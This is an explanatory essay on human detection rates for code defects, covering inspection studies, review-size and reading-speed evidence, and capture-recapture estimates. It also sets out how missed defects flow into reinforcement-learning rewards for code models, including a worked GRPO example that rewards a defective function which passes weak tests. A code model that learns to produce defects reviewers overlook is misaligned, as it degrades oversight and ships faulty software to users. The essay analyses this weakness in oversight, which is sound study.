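# Human ability to find defects in large machine-generated codebases

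## How code is reviewed and how human judgements become rewards

In code review, people read a program, or a change to one, before others come to depend on it. They look for defects, which are faults that make the code behave wrongly, leave it open to attack or make it hard to maintain. For decades the code under review was written by other people, but AI systems now write a large part of it. The companies that train those systems use human judgements of code, directly or indirectly, to decide which behaviour to reinforce. A defect that a reviewer misses can therefore harm both the software that contains it and the training of the model that wrote it.

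### A small change, from request to merge

Suppose a team needs a function that returns the items two lists have in common, each item once, in ascending order. A programmer writes it in five lines and submits them for review as a change, which is a set of edits submitted together and reviewed before they are added to the codebase (all the source code the team maintains). The code-hosting site GitHub calls a change a pull request. Other tools call it a diff, after the display that shows old lines beside new ones.

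*Critique*, by Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs, describes what happens next at Google, whose in-house review tool has the same name. The author uploads a snapshot of the change, which starts automatic analysers that look for problems such as style violations. Once satisfied with the results, the author sends the change to one or more reviewers. That request starts more checks, including automated tests, and a failure blocks the change. A reviewer then reads the diff and writes comments, which the author must address unless the reviewer marks them as optional. The author edits the code or argues back, then uploads a new snapshot, and they repeat the process if necessary. When satisfied, the reviewer marks the change "looks good to me", and the author can commit it to the codebase if a final run of the checks finds no problem. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* says that reviewers on GitHub can comment,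 approve or request changes, and that a project's administrators can require approval before merging.

Code review at Google is usually quick. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) analysed logs of about nine million changes made there from January 2014 to July 2016, years before coding agents (AI systems that plan, edit files, run programs and submit changes with little human involvement). The median change altered 24 lines. Fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one reviewer, over 80% needed at most one round of comments, and the median review took under four hours from start to finish. The median developer spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing. Even so, reviewing tens of thousands of changes a day takes thousands of developer-years per year, according to *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024).

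Finding defects is only part of what these reviewers do. An early Google employee who helped introduce code review there told Sadowski and colleagues that its main aim was to make developers write code that other developers could understand, with catching bugs a welcome but secondary benefit. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, by Bacchelli and Bird, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers at Microsoft and sorted 570 review comments by topic. Finding defects was the top reason people gave for reviewing, yet comments about defects made up a small share of the total and mostly concerned minor logic errors. The study can't provide a miss rate because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. It does suggest that approval is often closer to a statement that the reviewer understands the code and can accept it than to a finding that the code is sound after a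 search for defects. This matters when approved code is later used as a standard of correctness.

### Formal inspection

Review used to take much more work. In 1976, Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described the procedure he had developed at IBM. Four people take part: the program's designer, its coder, a tester, and a moderator who preferably comes from an unrelated project. Each studies the material alone beforehand. At the meeting one of them, usually the coder, paraphrases the work aloud, covering every piece of logic and following every branch at least once, while the others ask questions. The moderator records and classifies each error. The team doesn't look for solutions during the meeting, because Fagan thought a team worked best with one objective at a time. Sessions last two hours at most. The moderator writes a report within a day.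 The coder then makes the repairs, and the moderator checks that all of them were made. If the repairs affect more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again. For systems software, one inspection from overview to follow-up took 90 to 100 person-hours.

Ordinary code review today has little in common with this except that people read the code. Bacchelli and Bird define modern code review as informal, tool-based and regular. *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, by Yang, Gao and colleagues, draws on 327 studies published between 2013 and 2025 and describes a general workflow almost identical to Google's. Formal inspection is still used where failure would have very serious consequences. NASA, for example, still recommends peer reviews or inspections for all software that bears on safety or mission success. Any figure for how many defects "review" finds should therefore specify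 the kind of review, because results from four prepared people who have walked through every branch may not carry over to one colleague reading a diff between other tasks, or the reverse.

### A defect that passes its tests

People can look for faults in code by testing it or by reading it. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer, which gives firm evidence about that input but very little about others. Someone reading the code can reason about all inputs at once, but only as well as they understand the code.

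The five-line list function shows the difference, and it is a real one. ChatGPT wrote it as an answer to a problem in HumanEval, a collection of 164 short programming problems with tests attached, and Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, use it as their opening example. With its parts renamed, it works like this:

```python
def shared_items(first, second):
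    # Items found in both inputs, once each, in ascending order
    result = list(set(first) & set(second))
    result.sort()
    return list(set(result))
```

In Python a set is a collection with no duplicates and no guaranteed order. The third line finds the common elements and the fourth sorts them. The last line turns the sorted list back into a set, which discards the order. This was presumably meant to remove duplicates, but there were none left. Here are three of the HumanEval tests, with a fourth input from Liu and colleagues that exposes the fault. The faulty output is on their *EvalPlus Poster*.

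| First list | Second list | Program returns | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 3, 2, 8] | [] | [] | [] |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
| [6, 8, 1] | [6, 8, 1] | [8, 1, 6] | [1, 6, 8] |

The tests pass by luck. The standard version of Python stores a very small set in eight slots, puts each whole number in the slot that matches its remainder after division by eight, and reads the slots out in order. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 therefore come out ascending, while 8 goes in slot zero and comes out before 1 and 6. In all three HumanEval tests above, 8 is in the first list but never in the second, so it never reaches the output.

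If the team has only those three tests, this is a silent defect, meaning that no available test or error message reveals it. A reviewer who passes the function gives a false approval. Turning down correct code is a false rejection, and a complaint about a line that has nothing wrong with it is a false alarm. A reviewer's detection rate is the share of the defects present that they find, and the miss rate is one minus that. Measuring either rate requires knowing which defects are present, so experimenters often plant defects in the code, called seeded defects. Review coverage is the share of changes or lines that a person examines at all, and a high detection rate doesn't help find defects in the rest.

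HumanEval's problems came with fewer than ten tests each on average. Liu and colleagues raised the average to 764 and tried 26 models. The largest drop in measured success rates was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts the measure allowed. They also found mistakes in some of HumanEval's own reference solutions. Those models are obsolete, but scoring code with too few tests can still overstate how often it is correct.

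### How a score changes a model

Developers first train a language model to predict text, including a great deal of source code, and then improve it by reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain describe this second stage in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, drawing on accounts from 18 people in the industry. Each task has a prompt, such as a request to fix a bug, and a grader. The model attempts the task, the grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights to make the strategies behind high scores more likely.

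GRPO, a widely used training method, compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose a model writes the list function four times, and the three tests in the table above are used to score each version. Two versions are correct, one has the set defect, and one crashes. The three that run score 1 and the one that crashes scores 0, so the average is 0.75. GRPO makes attempts that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The defective version scores 0.25 above the average, the same as the two correct ones, so training strengthens whatever tendencies produced it. If all four versions had scored the same, they would have provided no training signal.

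*The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), points out that training reinforces incorrect behaviour when a wrong solution passes and penalises correct behaviour when a right solution fails.

### Where people come in

The most direct way to turn human judgements into rewards is to use a human reward, a rating or preference that a person gives and a developer uses in training. A rater might score one program out of ten or choose the better of two. Comparisons are popular because people agree more easily on which of two programs is better than on what a given score means.

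People can't judge every output of a training run, so developers often build a reward model, which learns to predict human ratings and stands in for the raters. Training a model against human judgements, with or without such a stand-in, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When the judgements are comparisons, the usual approach gives each answer a score r and fits the scores so that

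P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The formula predicts an even split when the scores are equal, and a win for A about 88% of the time when A leads by 2. It doesn't take into account whether the code works. If raters can't tell the defective list function from a sound one, they will choose based on length, layout or the friendliness of the comments, and the scores will reflect those preferences.

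Human feedback on coding agents is also sparse, as well as noisy and delayed, according to Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*. To make more use of it, they train a "critic" to predict 24 features of an agent's behaviour alongside any available human feedback. Developers can use the critic as a reward model or to choose among finished attempts. They tested it on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems where tests check the solutions. On the problems where the choice of attempt made a difference, picking the attempt the critic scored highest out of eight beat picking at random by 15.9 points.

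*The Verification Horizon* also covers training on what users write and do after an agent has finished. The Qwen Team call users the most faithful verifiers because the intention was theirs. That seems right about intention but is less convincing about defects, because a user has to notice a defect, such as a list that came back unsorted, before complaining about it. The paper also rates expert human review as faithful and robust, with scale as its only failing. Much of the evidence on human review bears on whether it is faithful when the code is long and unfamiliar to the expert.

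Much reinforcement learning for code now uses no ratings. *CodeMidas* (2026), for example, trains agents on the results of machine-written tests, without a reward model. Barber and Denain note that people in the field tend to treat RLHF and coding environments as separate categories, though both train language models by reinforcement. Yet their interviews show that coding environments still depend on human work. Contractors create tasks, typically for $200 to $2,000 each, and sometimes solve them blind to prove that a solution exists. Others check the contractors' work, and one interviewee worried about how to make sure that contractors weren't just using language models. Every test or grading rule that a person writes reflects someone's idea of correct behaviour.

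Ordinary code review also affects rewards, though less obviously. The Qwen Team build training tasks from GitHub pull requests that maintainers have merged. Their pipeline splits each pull request into the fix and its tests, and it keeps a grader only if the grader fails on the old code and passes on the merged fix. If the maintainer missed a defect in that fix, any test that caught the defect would fail on the merged code, and the pipeline would repair or discard the test. A solution with the same defect could then be graded as correct.

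The Qwen Team built an AI judge to filter out unreliable tasks after finding instructions only a few words long, instructions that pointed to private Slack discussions, and tests that passed only if the code reproduced the original programmer's typos. They checked the judge against human annotations. Its best F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall, with 100 as perfect) were about 95 for deciding whether an instruction was clear and about 81 for deciding whether the tests matched the instruction. Both scores measure agreement with the human labels, so the judge was marked wrong when it correctly assessed a test suite that an annotator had misread.

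### The chain of claims

The worry about human reviewers and AI training is an argument in several steps, and evidence for one step isn't automatically evidence for the next. Reviewers could be poor at finding defects and do little damage to training, for instance if every attempt at a task shared the same unnoticed fault, since a comparison among them would then favour none. The steps are these:

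1. People who review code miss some of its defects.
2. They miss more as the code grows in volume and strangeness, with more changes to read, longer ones, and less of the surrounding code familiar.
3. Rewards inherit the misses. When the person behind a rating, a preference, a test or an accepted fix has overlooked a defect, code with that defect can earn full marks, and reward accuracy (how closely rewards follow the true quality of the outputs) goes down.
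4. Training responds to the rewards it gets, so the model becomes more likely to write code with the kinds of defect that people overlook.

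## What a detection rate measures and what studies of review have found

A detection rate is the number of defects found divided by the number present. Reviewers miss some defects, but a review reveals only how many they found, so the rate can't be calculated from the review alone. A reviewer who reports six real defects has a rate of 100% if the code had six, 50% if it had twelve and 10% if it had sixty.

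Published figures also have confusing names. Fagan called the fraction above "error detection efficiency". *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) uses "fault detection rate" for the number of faults a person finds per hour, so a fast reader can have a high rate while missing most of the faults.

A detection rate differs from the rate at which reviewers reach the correct verdict on a change. Suppose a reviewer has an even chance of spotting each defect, independently of the others. If a change has one defect, the reviewer wrongly approves it half the time. If it has three, the reviewer spots at least one 87.5% of the time and sends the change back, but spots all three only 12.5% of the time. Most of the changes sent back will therefore return with some defects fixed and others still present.

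The count also depends on what the counter calls a defect. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, found three definitions in use. Some researchers count only failures, where the running program does something wrong. Others count faults, meaning incorrect code whether or not it ever causes a failure. The broadest definition covers any departure from quality, including code that works but is hard to follow. The list function that sorts its result and then turns it back into a set illustrates the difference. If the rest of the program passes it only whole numbers from 0 to 7, the output always happens to come out in order, so a researcher who counts failures would find none. One who counts faults would find one, and a reviewer using the broadest definition might also count a vague variable name.

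### Ways to find the denominator

Experimenters who plant defects in code know exactly how many they planted, so they can calculate what share of those reviewers find, though the code may well contain others. But they can plant only the kinds of defects they think of. A swapped comparison sign is easy to plant and may be easier to spot than a missing piece of logic or a misunderstanding that runs through several files. Some experimenters instead reuse real defects that the original programmers recorded. These are more natural, but someone had to find each one first. Defects that everyone overlooks are counted neither as found nor as missed, so the measured detection rate is too high.

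Another approach is to add the defects that tests and users find later to those that reviewers found, and treat the sum as the total number of defects in the code. This method misses defects in code that nobody runs and defects that cause no visible failure. It also misses most maintainability problems, because users don't report confusing code.

It is also hard to connect a bug report to the review that missed the defect. McIntosh and colleagues left Android and LibreOffice out of an earlier analysis because so many reviews there had no link to a bug report. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeated that analysis on Qt, a large C++ project, and Google's Chrome browser. Krutauz's team assigned a defect to a release if someone reported it before the next release came out, and counted defects by directory. The apparent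 effect of measures such as the number of reviewers and the length of the discussion changed from release to release and with the choice of other variables, and models without any review measures fitted as well or better. A module's size and past defects predicted later defects much more reliably.

The results for Qt and Chrome are unstable partly because changes merged without discussion tended to touch files that already had a long record of defects. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that unreviewed commits are twice as likely as reviewed ones to introduce defects, but teams don't choose at random which commits to leave unreviewed, so this difference may also partly reflect the kind of code involved. It is very hard to separate the effect of review from the effect of the code being reviewed, so the unstable results don't show that reviewers catch nothing.

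### Estimating from two reviewers

The remaining method, capture–recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, a biologist nets some, marks them, releases them and nets again. The share of marked fish in the second catch indicates what share of the lake's fish was in the first. For code, two reviewers read the same change separately, and their lists of defects serve as the two catches.

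Say one reviewer finds 20 defects, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20, which is half. If that reviewer does equally well on the defects the first one missed, then the 15 are half of everything present:

estimated defects present = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different defects, so they both missed an estimated 5. Their estimated detection rates are 67% and 50% individually, and 83% as a pair. This method doesn't require planting defects or waiting for users to report them.

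The calculation assumes that one reviewer's finding a defect makes the other no more likely to find it. That is rarely true, because some defects are easy for nearly everyone and others are hard for nearly everyone. Suppose a change has 40 defects, 20 easy and 20 hard. Each reviewer has a 90% chance of spotting any easy one and a 10% chance of spotting any hard one. On average they would get these results:

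| Defects | Present | First reviewer finds | Second reviewer finds | Both find | Neither finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 18 | 18 | 16.2 | 0.2 |
| Hard | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 16.2 |
| All | 40 | 20 | 20 | 16.4 | 16.4 |

The estimate is now 20 × 20 / 16.4, or about 24. The reviewers have found 23.6 defects between them, so they would conclude that less than one remains, when in fact there are more than 16. In general, if N defects are present, the method gives roughly

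N × ab / (ab + c)

where a and b are the two reviewers' average detection rates and c is the covariance of their chances across defects. The covariance is positive when the same defects are easy for both people, and the estimate is then too low. At the extreme, a hundred extra defects that neither reviewer could ever see would leave the estimate exactly where it was.

The estimate can also be too high. If one person reads for security and the other for arithmetic, their lists overlap less and the estimate goes up. False alarms also raise it. If 5 of the first reviewer's 20 reports were mistaken and the second reviewer didn't share them, the right calculation would be 15 × 15 / 10, which gives 22.5 rather than 30. When the overlap is small, chance differences in it can change the estimate considerably. With 8 shared defects instead of 10, the estimate from the original counts would be 37.5.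 If the two reviewers have similar training and the same instructions, and someone has removed the false alarms, the result is probably best read as a lower limit.

### The 82% figure

In a 1976 paper, Fagan reported a much higher detection rate than most experiments have found. The insurer Aetna had written a COBOL program of 4,439 statements, excluding comments, and three to five people had inspected its design and then its code. The inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements (roughly a thousand lines of code, or KLOC). Unit tests, which exercise one part of a program at a time, found another 8 per thousand. Acceptance testing and six months of use revealed no more. The inspections therefore found 38 of the 46 errors found per thousand statements, or 82%.

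The 46 includes only errors found by the end of those six months. If the program held another 10 undetected errors per thousand statements, the true detection rate was 38 out of 56, or 68%. If it held another 20, the rate was 58%.

The 38 errors found by inspection also combine two inspections, so 82% isn't a rate for reading code. In a systems-programming project, Fagan reports, design and code inspections together found about two-thirds of the errors reported during development, and each on its own found fewer. The tests ran after the inspections and could find only what the inspectors had missed, so 38 against 8 doesn't show that inspection finds more errors than testing. Testers who went first might have found many of the same errors. But some of the errors the inspectors found may have been ones no test could detect, since a sample error list in the paper includes a comment that needs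 expanding.

Fagan warned that the paper's operating-system results depended on many factors and were only illustrations. Other researchers compared Fagan inspection with two alternatives on programs that were already fairly reliable. Participants found more errors with Fagan inspection than with the other two methods, but they found no more than half of the known errors with any of the three.

Fagan also suggested using the detection rate for planning. If inspections usually find half the errors and this one found 10, the team can expect another 10. That works only if this inspection matched the usual rate. A short list of errors could come from a clean program or a poor inspection, and the formula predicts few remaining errors in both cases.

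### Reading compared with testing

Basili and Selby measured detection against a more reliable total, 34 known faults in four programs of 145 to 365 lines. All the faults in two of the programs dated from the original development, while the other two programs had a mixture of original and seeded faults. The 74 participants were 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland, in two groups, and 32 professionals from NASA and the contractor Computer Sciences Corporation, who had an average of ten years' experience.

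Each person used three methods, each on a different program. In code reading, they worked out what each small piece of the program did, combined these findings into a description of the whole, and compared that with the specification. They never ran the program. In functional testing, they chose inputs from the specification without seeing the code. In structural testing, they saw the code and chose inputs until every statement had run, and only then received the specification to check the outputs against. Everyone in a group worked on the same program on the same day so that nobody could pass on tips.

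On average, people found 54% of the faults by reading, 55% by functional testing and 41% by structural testing. The professionals did best by reading, finding 16 percentage points more of the faults than with the two kinds of testing (95% confidence interval 10 to 22), which puts their rate for reading at roughly 60%. Most of their previous experience was in functional testing, so familiarity doesn't explain the advantage. One group of students found about as many faults by reading as by functional testing, and the other group showed no statistically significant differences between the methods.

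The rates behind these averages varied widely by kind of fault. Readers found 71% of the faults in calculations but only 21% of those in the use of data structures, though there were only three data-structure faults. Reading worked better than testing for interface faults, where one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another. Functional testing worked better for control faults, which send the program down the wrong path. Testers found about two-thirds of these and readers about 43%. Rates also varied by program. Across all methods, the professionals found about 75% of the faults in a set of list-handling routines, 47% in a text formatter and 28% in a database program. The database program was the longest, but it also differed from the others in purpose and in the faults it contained.

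Basili and Selby recorded every input the testers tried and worked out which faults had affected the output. On average, the inputs exposed 68% of a program's faults, and the testers reported about 70% of the exposed ones. Someone who judges code by running it can therefore miss a fault even when its effects are on the screen.

The programs in the experiment had no comments, which made them harder to read. Most other conditions favored the participants, who had training, a written specification, an average of more than three hours per program and no job other than finding faults.

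### Differences between reviewers, and what a second one adds

Individual scores in the experiment ranged from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Some of that spread comes from the programs and methods, but much of it seems to come from differences between people. The most senior professionals found the most faults, but across all participants, years of experience had a correlation of only 0.22 with the number of faults found, so experience accounts for about 5% of the variation.

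The professionals also overestimated how much they had found. On average they thought they had found 75% of the faults, when they had found 50%. Readers' estimates correlated fairly well with their actual results (0.79), but functional testers' estimates didn't correlate with theirs at all. Confidence based on running a program a few times may therefore be less justified than confidence based on reading its code.

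Security defects show a similar pattern. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities were of three standard types: cross-site scripting, where an attacker plants a script in a page that others will view; cross-site request forgery, where a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send commands to a site the visitor is logged in to; and SQL injection, where an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input. None of the developers found all seven, and those with more experience weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Reviewers may therefore differ partly in how readily they report a suspected problem, and a detection rate without a count of false alarms can make someone who reports everything look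 more skilled than they are.

With so much variation, adding a second reviewer seems worthwhile, but how much it helps depends on how differently the two people read. If two people each find half the defects and their chances are independent, together they find 75%. In the example with easy and hard defects, each also finds half, but together they find only 59%, because the second person mostly finds defects the first already found.

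Experiments support both the gain from adding reviewers and the limit on that gain. In one, 59 experienced professionals looked for errors in a small PL/I program using one of seven methods. The most effective method, in both errors found and cost, was to have two people test the program independently and then pool their findings. At Lucent, researchers followed 88 inspections of a compiler over 18 months, randomly assigning one, two or four reviewers to each team and one or two teams to each piece of code. Porter and Siy, who studied why some inspections find more defects than others, concluded that improvement depended mainly on better detection techniques, not on better ways of organising the process. That makes sense if the hard defects are hard for everyone, since more readers using the same technique will mostly find the same easy ones.

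### What reviewers mostly find

The rates given so far mainly concern functional defects, which make a program do the wrong thing. Most of what reviewers report is maintainability defects, such as duplicated code, misleading names and awkward structure, which do not affect the program's visible behaviour. Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 388 findings from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews, counting anything the review team agreed was a departure from quality. Three-quarters of the findings were maintainability defects.

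Other researchers have found similar proportions. Siy and Votta, whose work Mäntylä and Lassenius discuss, looked at 130 inspection sessions and judged 18% of the findings to be functional defects, 60% maintainability defects and 22% false alarms. Excluding the false alarms, 77% of the findings were maintainability defects. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports the same 75:25 split between maintainability and functional changes among more than 1,400 changes that programmers made during review in two open-source projects.

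Maintainability defects are worth finding. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment in which programmers worked on two systems that did the same job, one with a worse structure that no ordinary test would have caught. Adding features to the worse-structured system took 28% longer, and fixing errors took 36% longer.

But three-quarters is a share of the defects that reviewers found, and it doesn't measure what share of either kind they missed. A team could get a 75:25 split because its code had few functional defects or because its reviewers overlooked most of them. The split also depends on when the review takes place. The reviews that Mäntylä studied followed some light functional testing, which had presumably removed the more obvious functional defects.

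### Laboratory rates and everyday comments

Reports from inside companies can seem to contradict the experiments. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that reviews at Microsoft often fail to find functional problems serious enough to block a change. Only about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned maintainability. When Bacchelli and Bird sorted Microsoft review comments by topic, improvements such as readability and consistency ranked first and defects fourth, according to *the unexpected outcomes of code review* (2013), a blog post about their paper. In the reviews that researchers examined for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, about 1% of comments dealt with security.

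These findings are compatible because the share of comments that concern defects differs from the detection rate, which is the share of defects that reviewers find. For example, two teams could each write changes containing 100 functional defects. Reviewers on one team might find 60 of them and write 340 comments about other things, while reviewers on the other find 10 and write 57 other comments. About 15% of comments would concern defects on both teams, but the detection rates would be 60% and 10%.

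The sampling also matters because Bacchelli and Bird drew their comments from discussion threads with at least two comments. This excluded exchanges in which a reviewer pointed out a bug and the author fixed it without replying, but allowed arguments about style, which invite replies.

Everyday code probably also has fewer functional defects to find. The programs in Basili and Selby's experiment had about 40 known faults per thousand lines, close to the 46 errors per thousand statements at Aetna. A change that reaches a reviewer today has usually been compiled and often checked with automatic analysers and tests, so many changes may have no functional defects for a reviewer to find.

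Even so, detection rates in ordinary review could well be lower than in the laboratory, because participants in an experiment know there is something to find and have hours to find it. A colleague who opens a change between other tasks has neither advantage. In an online experiment, 146 participants, most of them developers, reviewed code that failed to check its input properly. Prompting them about the problem helped, but many still missed it when the code didn't suggest a familiar kind of attack. Without a prompt, reviewers in ordinary work would presumably miss such a flaw more often.

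Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that coding agents have made mandatory human review redundant, and cites the Microsoft work by Czerwonka and colleagues as evidence that people are unreliable at catching deep logical bugs. The conclusion may be right, but the Microsoft work doesn't support it, because it reported what reviewers commented on and did not count what they missed. Monperrus also cites the paper to support the claim that reviews of agent-written code turn into rubber stamps, although it appeared in 2015, years before coding agents existed.

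### How far the figures reach

The experiments suggest that one careful person finds about half of the functional defects in a small program. Basili and Selby's three groups averaged 55%, 40% and 50% across all methods, and the professionals found roughly 60% by reading. Individual results vary widely, and one reviewer may find all of the defects in a given program or none. Formal inspection of design and code together caught between two-thirds and 82% of errors, counting only the errors that someone eventually found. The Microsoft studies do not support any detection rate for ordinary review of everyday changes.

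Most of this evidence comes from code small enough for one person to keep in mind. The programs with a reliable count of faults had fewer than 400 lines, and reviewers could check them against a specification. Nobody in these experiments had to review a change spread over dozens of files in a codebase of millions of lines, find faults that appear only when several machines act at once, or assess code whose purpose no one had written down. People also wrote the programs, and the faults were those that human programmers make or that experimenters thought to plant.

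## Size of the change, reading speed and fatigue

Basili and Selby's participants spent more than three hours, on average, on programs of at most 365 lines, a rate of roughly 120 lines an hour or slower, and found only about half the faults. Reviewers at work rarely have that much time for a program of that size. The usual advice is to review no more than a few hundred lines at a time, at no more than a few hundred lines an hour, and to stop after about an hour.

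Someone reading a lot of code can miss defects for several reasons, though people often explain all of this advice by fatigue. Suppose a reviewer spends two hours on a 1,600-line change and misses a defect on line 1,500. The change may have been too long to keep in mind, so that the reviewer had forgotten a condition on line 200 that line 1,500 breaks. The pace, 800 lines an hour, may have been too fast to follow the logic anywhere, in which case the reviewer would have been just as likely to miss a defect on line 15. The reviewer's attention may have worn down during the second hour. Or the reviewer may have stopped expecting to find anything because the last forty changes were clean.

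The right remedy depends on why a reviewer finds few defects. Splitting a change into four parts helps someone who loses track of it, but not someone who then reads all four parts at 800 lines an hour. A break may restore a tired reviewer, but it won't help if there are few defects to find. It is rarely possible to separate these causes using records of ordinary reviews, because the number of lines in a change equals the reading speed multiplied by the hours spent. A longer change requires faster reading, more time, or both, so comparing long changes with short ones also compares different speeds and times.

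### Where the usual limits come from

Much of the current advice comes from a study by Smart Bear Software, now SmartBear, at Cisco Systems. For ten months, ending in 2006, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to Cisco's teleconferencing product before adding it to the codebase. They used Code Collaborator, a review tool sold by SmartBear, which logged the lines, hours and defects in each review. The company's summary, *largest case study code reviews ever* in CM Crossroads, reports 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. It recommends 200 lines as a good limit for one review, 400 as the absolute maximum, and 400 to 500 lines an hour as the top speed. Above 1,000 lines an hour, the company concluded, the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code at all. The reported totals give an average of 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the recommended maximum, though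 a few very large changes could account for that.

SmartBear had a commercial interest in the result, so Conley approached the full write-up warily in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, which describes how the company counted defects. A defect was any change to the code that wouldn't have happened without the review, so a better variable name counted as well as a fix for a security hole. The analysts didn't fully trust the defects that reviewers had logged in the tool, so they picked 300 reviews at random and counted defects from the discussions. The average was 32 defects per thousand lines. They found none in 61% of the sampled reviews, and between 10 and 130 per thousand lines in the rest.

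The best-known result is that reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a change exceeded 200 lines. That number is the defects present per thousand lines multiplied by the fraction reviewers detect. SmartBear treated it as a measure of how well people were reviewing, but the study measured neither factor separately. For example, suppose a 100-line change of new logic contains 5 defects, and a 2,000-line change, mostly moved files and renamed functions, contains 10. A reviewer who finds 60% of the defects in each change finds 30 per thousand lines in the small one and 3 per thousand in the large one.

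The result on speed has a different weakness, which is that finding defects itself slows a review down. Reviewers who covered fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects per thousand lines than average, and 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour were below average. But for each defect, the reviewer has to work out what is wrong, write a comment and perhaps argue about it. Suppose reading a 200-line change takes 20 minutes and each defect adds 4. A change with one defect then takes 24 minutes, which is 500 lines an hour, and yields 5 defects per thousand lines. A change with ten defects takes an hour, which is 200 lines an hour, and yields 50. The slower review looks ten times as effective, though the reviewer read both changes at the same pace and found every defect in each.

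SmartBear also reported that reviewers found about 15 defects an hour whatever the size of the change, and that 94% of reviews stayed under 20 an hour. Since most of the sampled reviews found nothing, 15 an hour looks more like an upper limit than a steady rate. If each defect took four minutes of work, a reviewer could find at most 15 an hour.

CM Crossroads derives the one-hour limit by dividing 400 lines by a rate of 400 lines an hour, and adds that concentration generally fades after 60 to 90 minutes. According to Conley, the full write-up does report a sharp drop in effectiveness after about an hour. But reviews that last more than an hour usually involve large changes, so the size of the change could explain the drop.

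In about 15% of the reviews, the author had added notes to guide the reviewer, and reviewers found hardly any defects in these. SmartBear considered whether the notes had lulled reviewers into checking only what the author pointed out, but after reading a sample of the reviews, it concluded that authors had found their own mistakes while writing the notes. Conley thought the lulling more likely, and wanted to know how often reviewers had found defects in the lines with notes. Either could be right, and a low defect count alone doesn't show whether the code was good or the reviewing poor. Yet SmartBear took a low count as a sign of good code when the author had written notes, and as a sign of poor reviewing when the change was long.

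According to a widely copied version of the advice, reviewers who keep to these limits will find 70 to 90% of the defects. The Cisco data can't support that figure, because calculating a detection rate requires the total number of defects present, which the data don't include. The limits may still be sensible, but working developers seem to tolerate much larger changes. In one survey, the median answer for the largest acceptable change was 800 lines.

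### Does slower reading find more?

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, by developers following the Personal Software Process, a method in which people log their time and every defect they find. The logs include defects found later, in compiling and testing, so they show what share of the known defects each review caught. After controlling for differences in ability and other factors that might make both slow reading and good results more likely, they found that slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers caught more than half of the defects in their code. However, they were reading small programs that they had written themselves, and someone who reads a stranger's code at the same speed might do better or worse.

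Evidence from larger projects is less consistent. NASA's guidelines recommend a slow pace for inspections, measured in pages per hour of meeting. *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) checked the guidelines against records from 81 projects, which covered requirements, designs and test plans as well as code. Before 1995, the 115 inspections that kept to the recommended pace found an average of 15.6 defects, against 7.4 for the 355 that didn't. From 1995 on, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, a difference that chance could easily explain. Shull and Seaman had earlier found an advantage for slow inspections in the later period too, but it disappeared when they used a more suitable statistical test and corrected records in which some NASA centres had multiplied the length of each meeting by the number of people present.

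The NASA records also conflict with the advice on session length. The guidelines recommend meetings of less than two hours, but reviewers found an average of 23.6 defects per meeting in the 36 longer meetings and only 7.1 in the 644 shorter ones. The longer meetings probably covered more material, or ran on because there was so much to discuss, just as defects may have slowed some reviews at Cisco. Reviewers are unlikely to have become better at finding defects after two hours.

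Shull and Seaman found that, over both periods together, slow inspections turned up more defects per page but fewer per hour of effort. A team with a fixed number of hours therefore has to choose between covering more code and finding more of the defects in the code it reads.

Teams ultimately care about how many defects reach users. Krutauz and colleagues, whose analysis of Qt and Chrome gave unstable results for review measures, included reading speed among them. They counted a review as rushed if it went faster than 200 lines an hour. In one Qt release, the number of rushed reviews was among the strongest predictors of later defects. In Chrome, review measures mostly had no statistically significant effect. Removing all the review measures lowered the share of variation that the model explained from 66% to 64% for that Qt release, and from 61% to 60% for one Chrome release.

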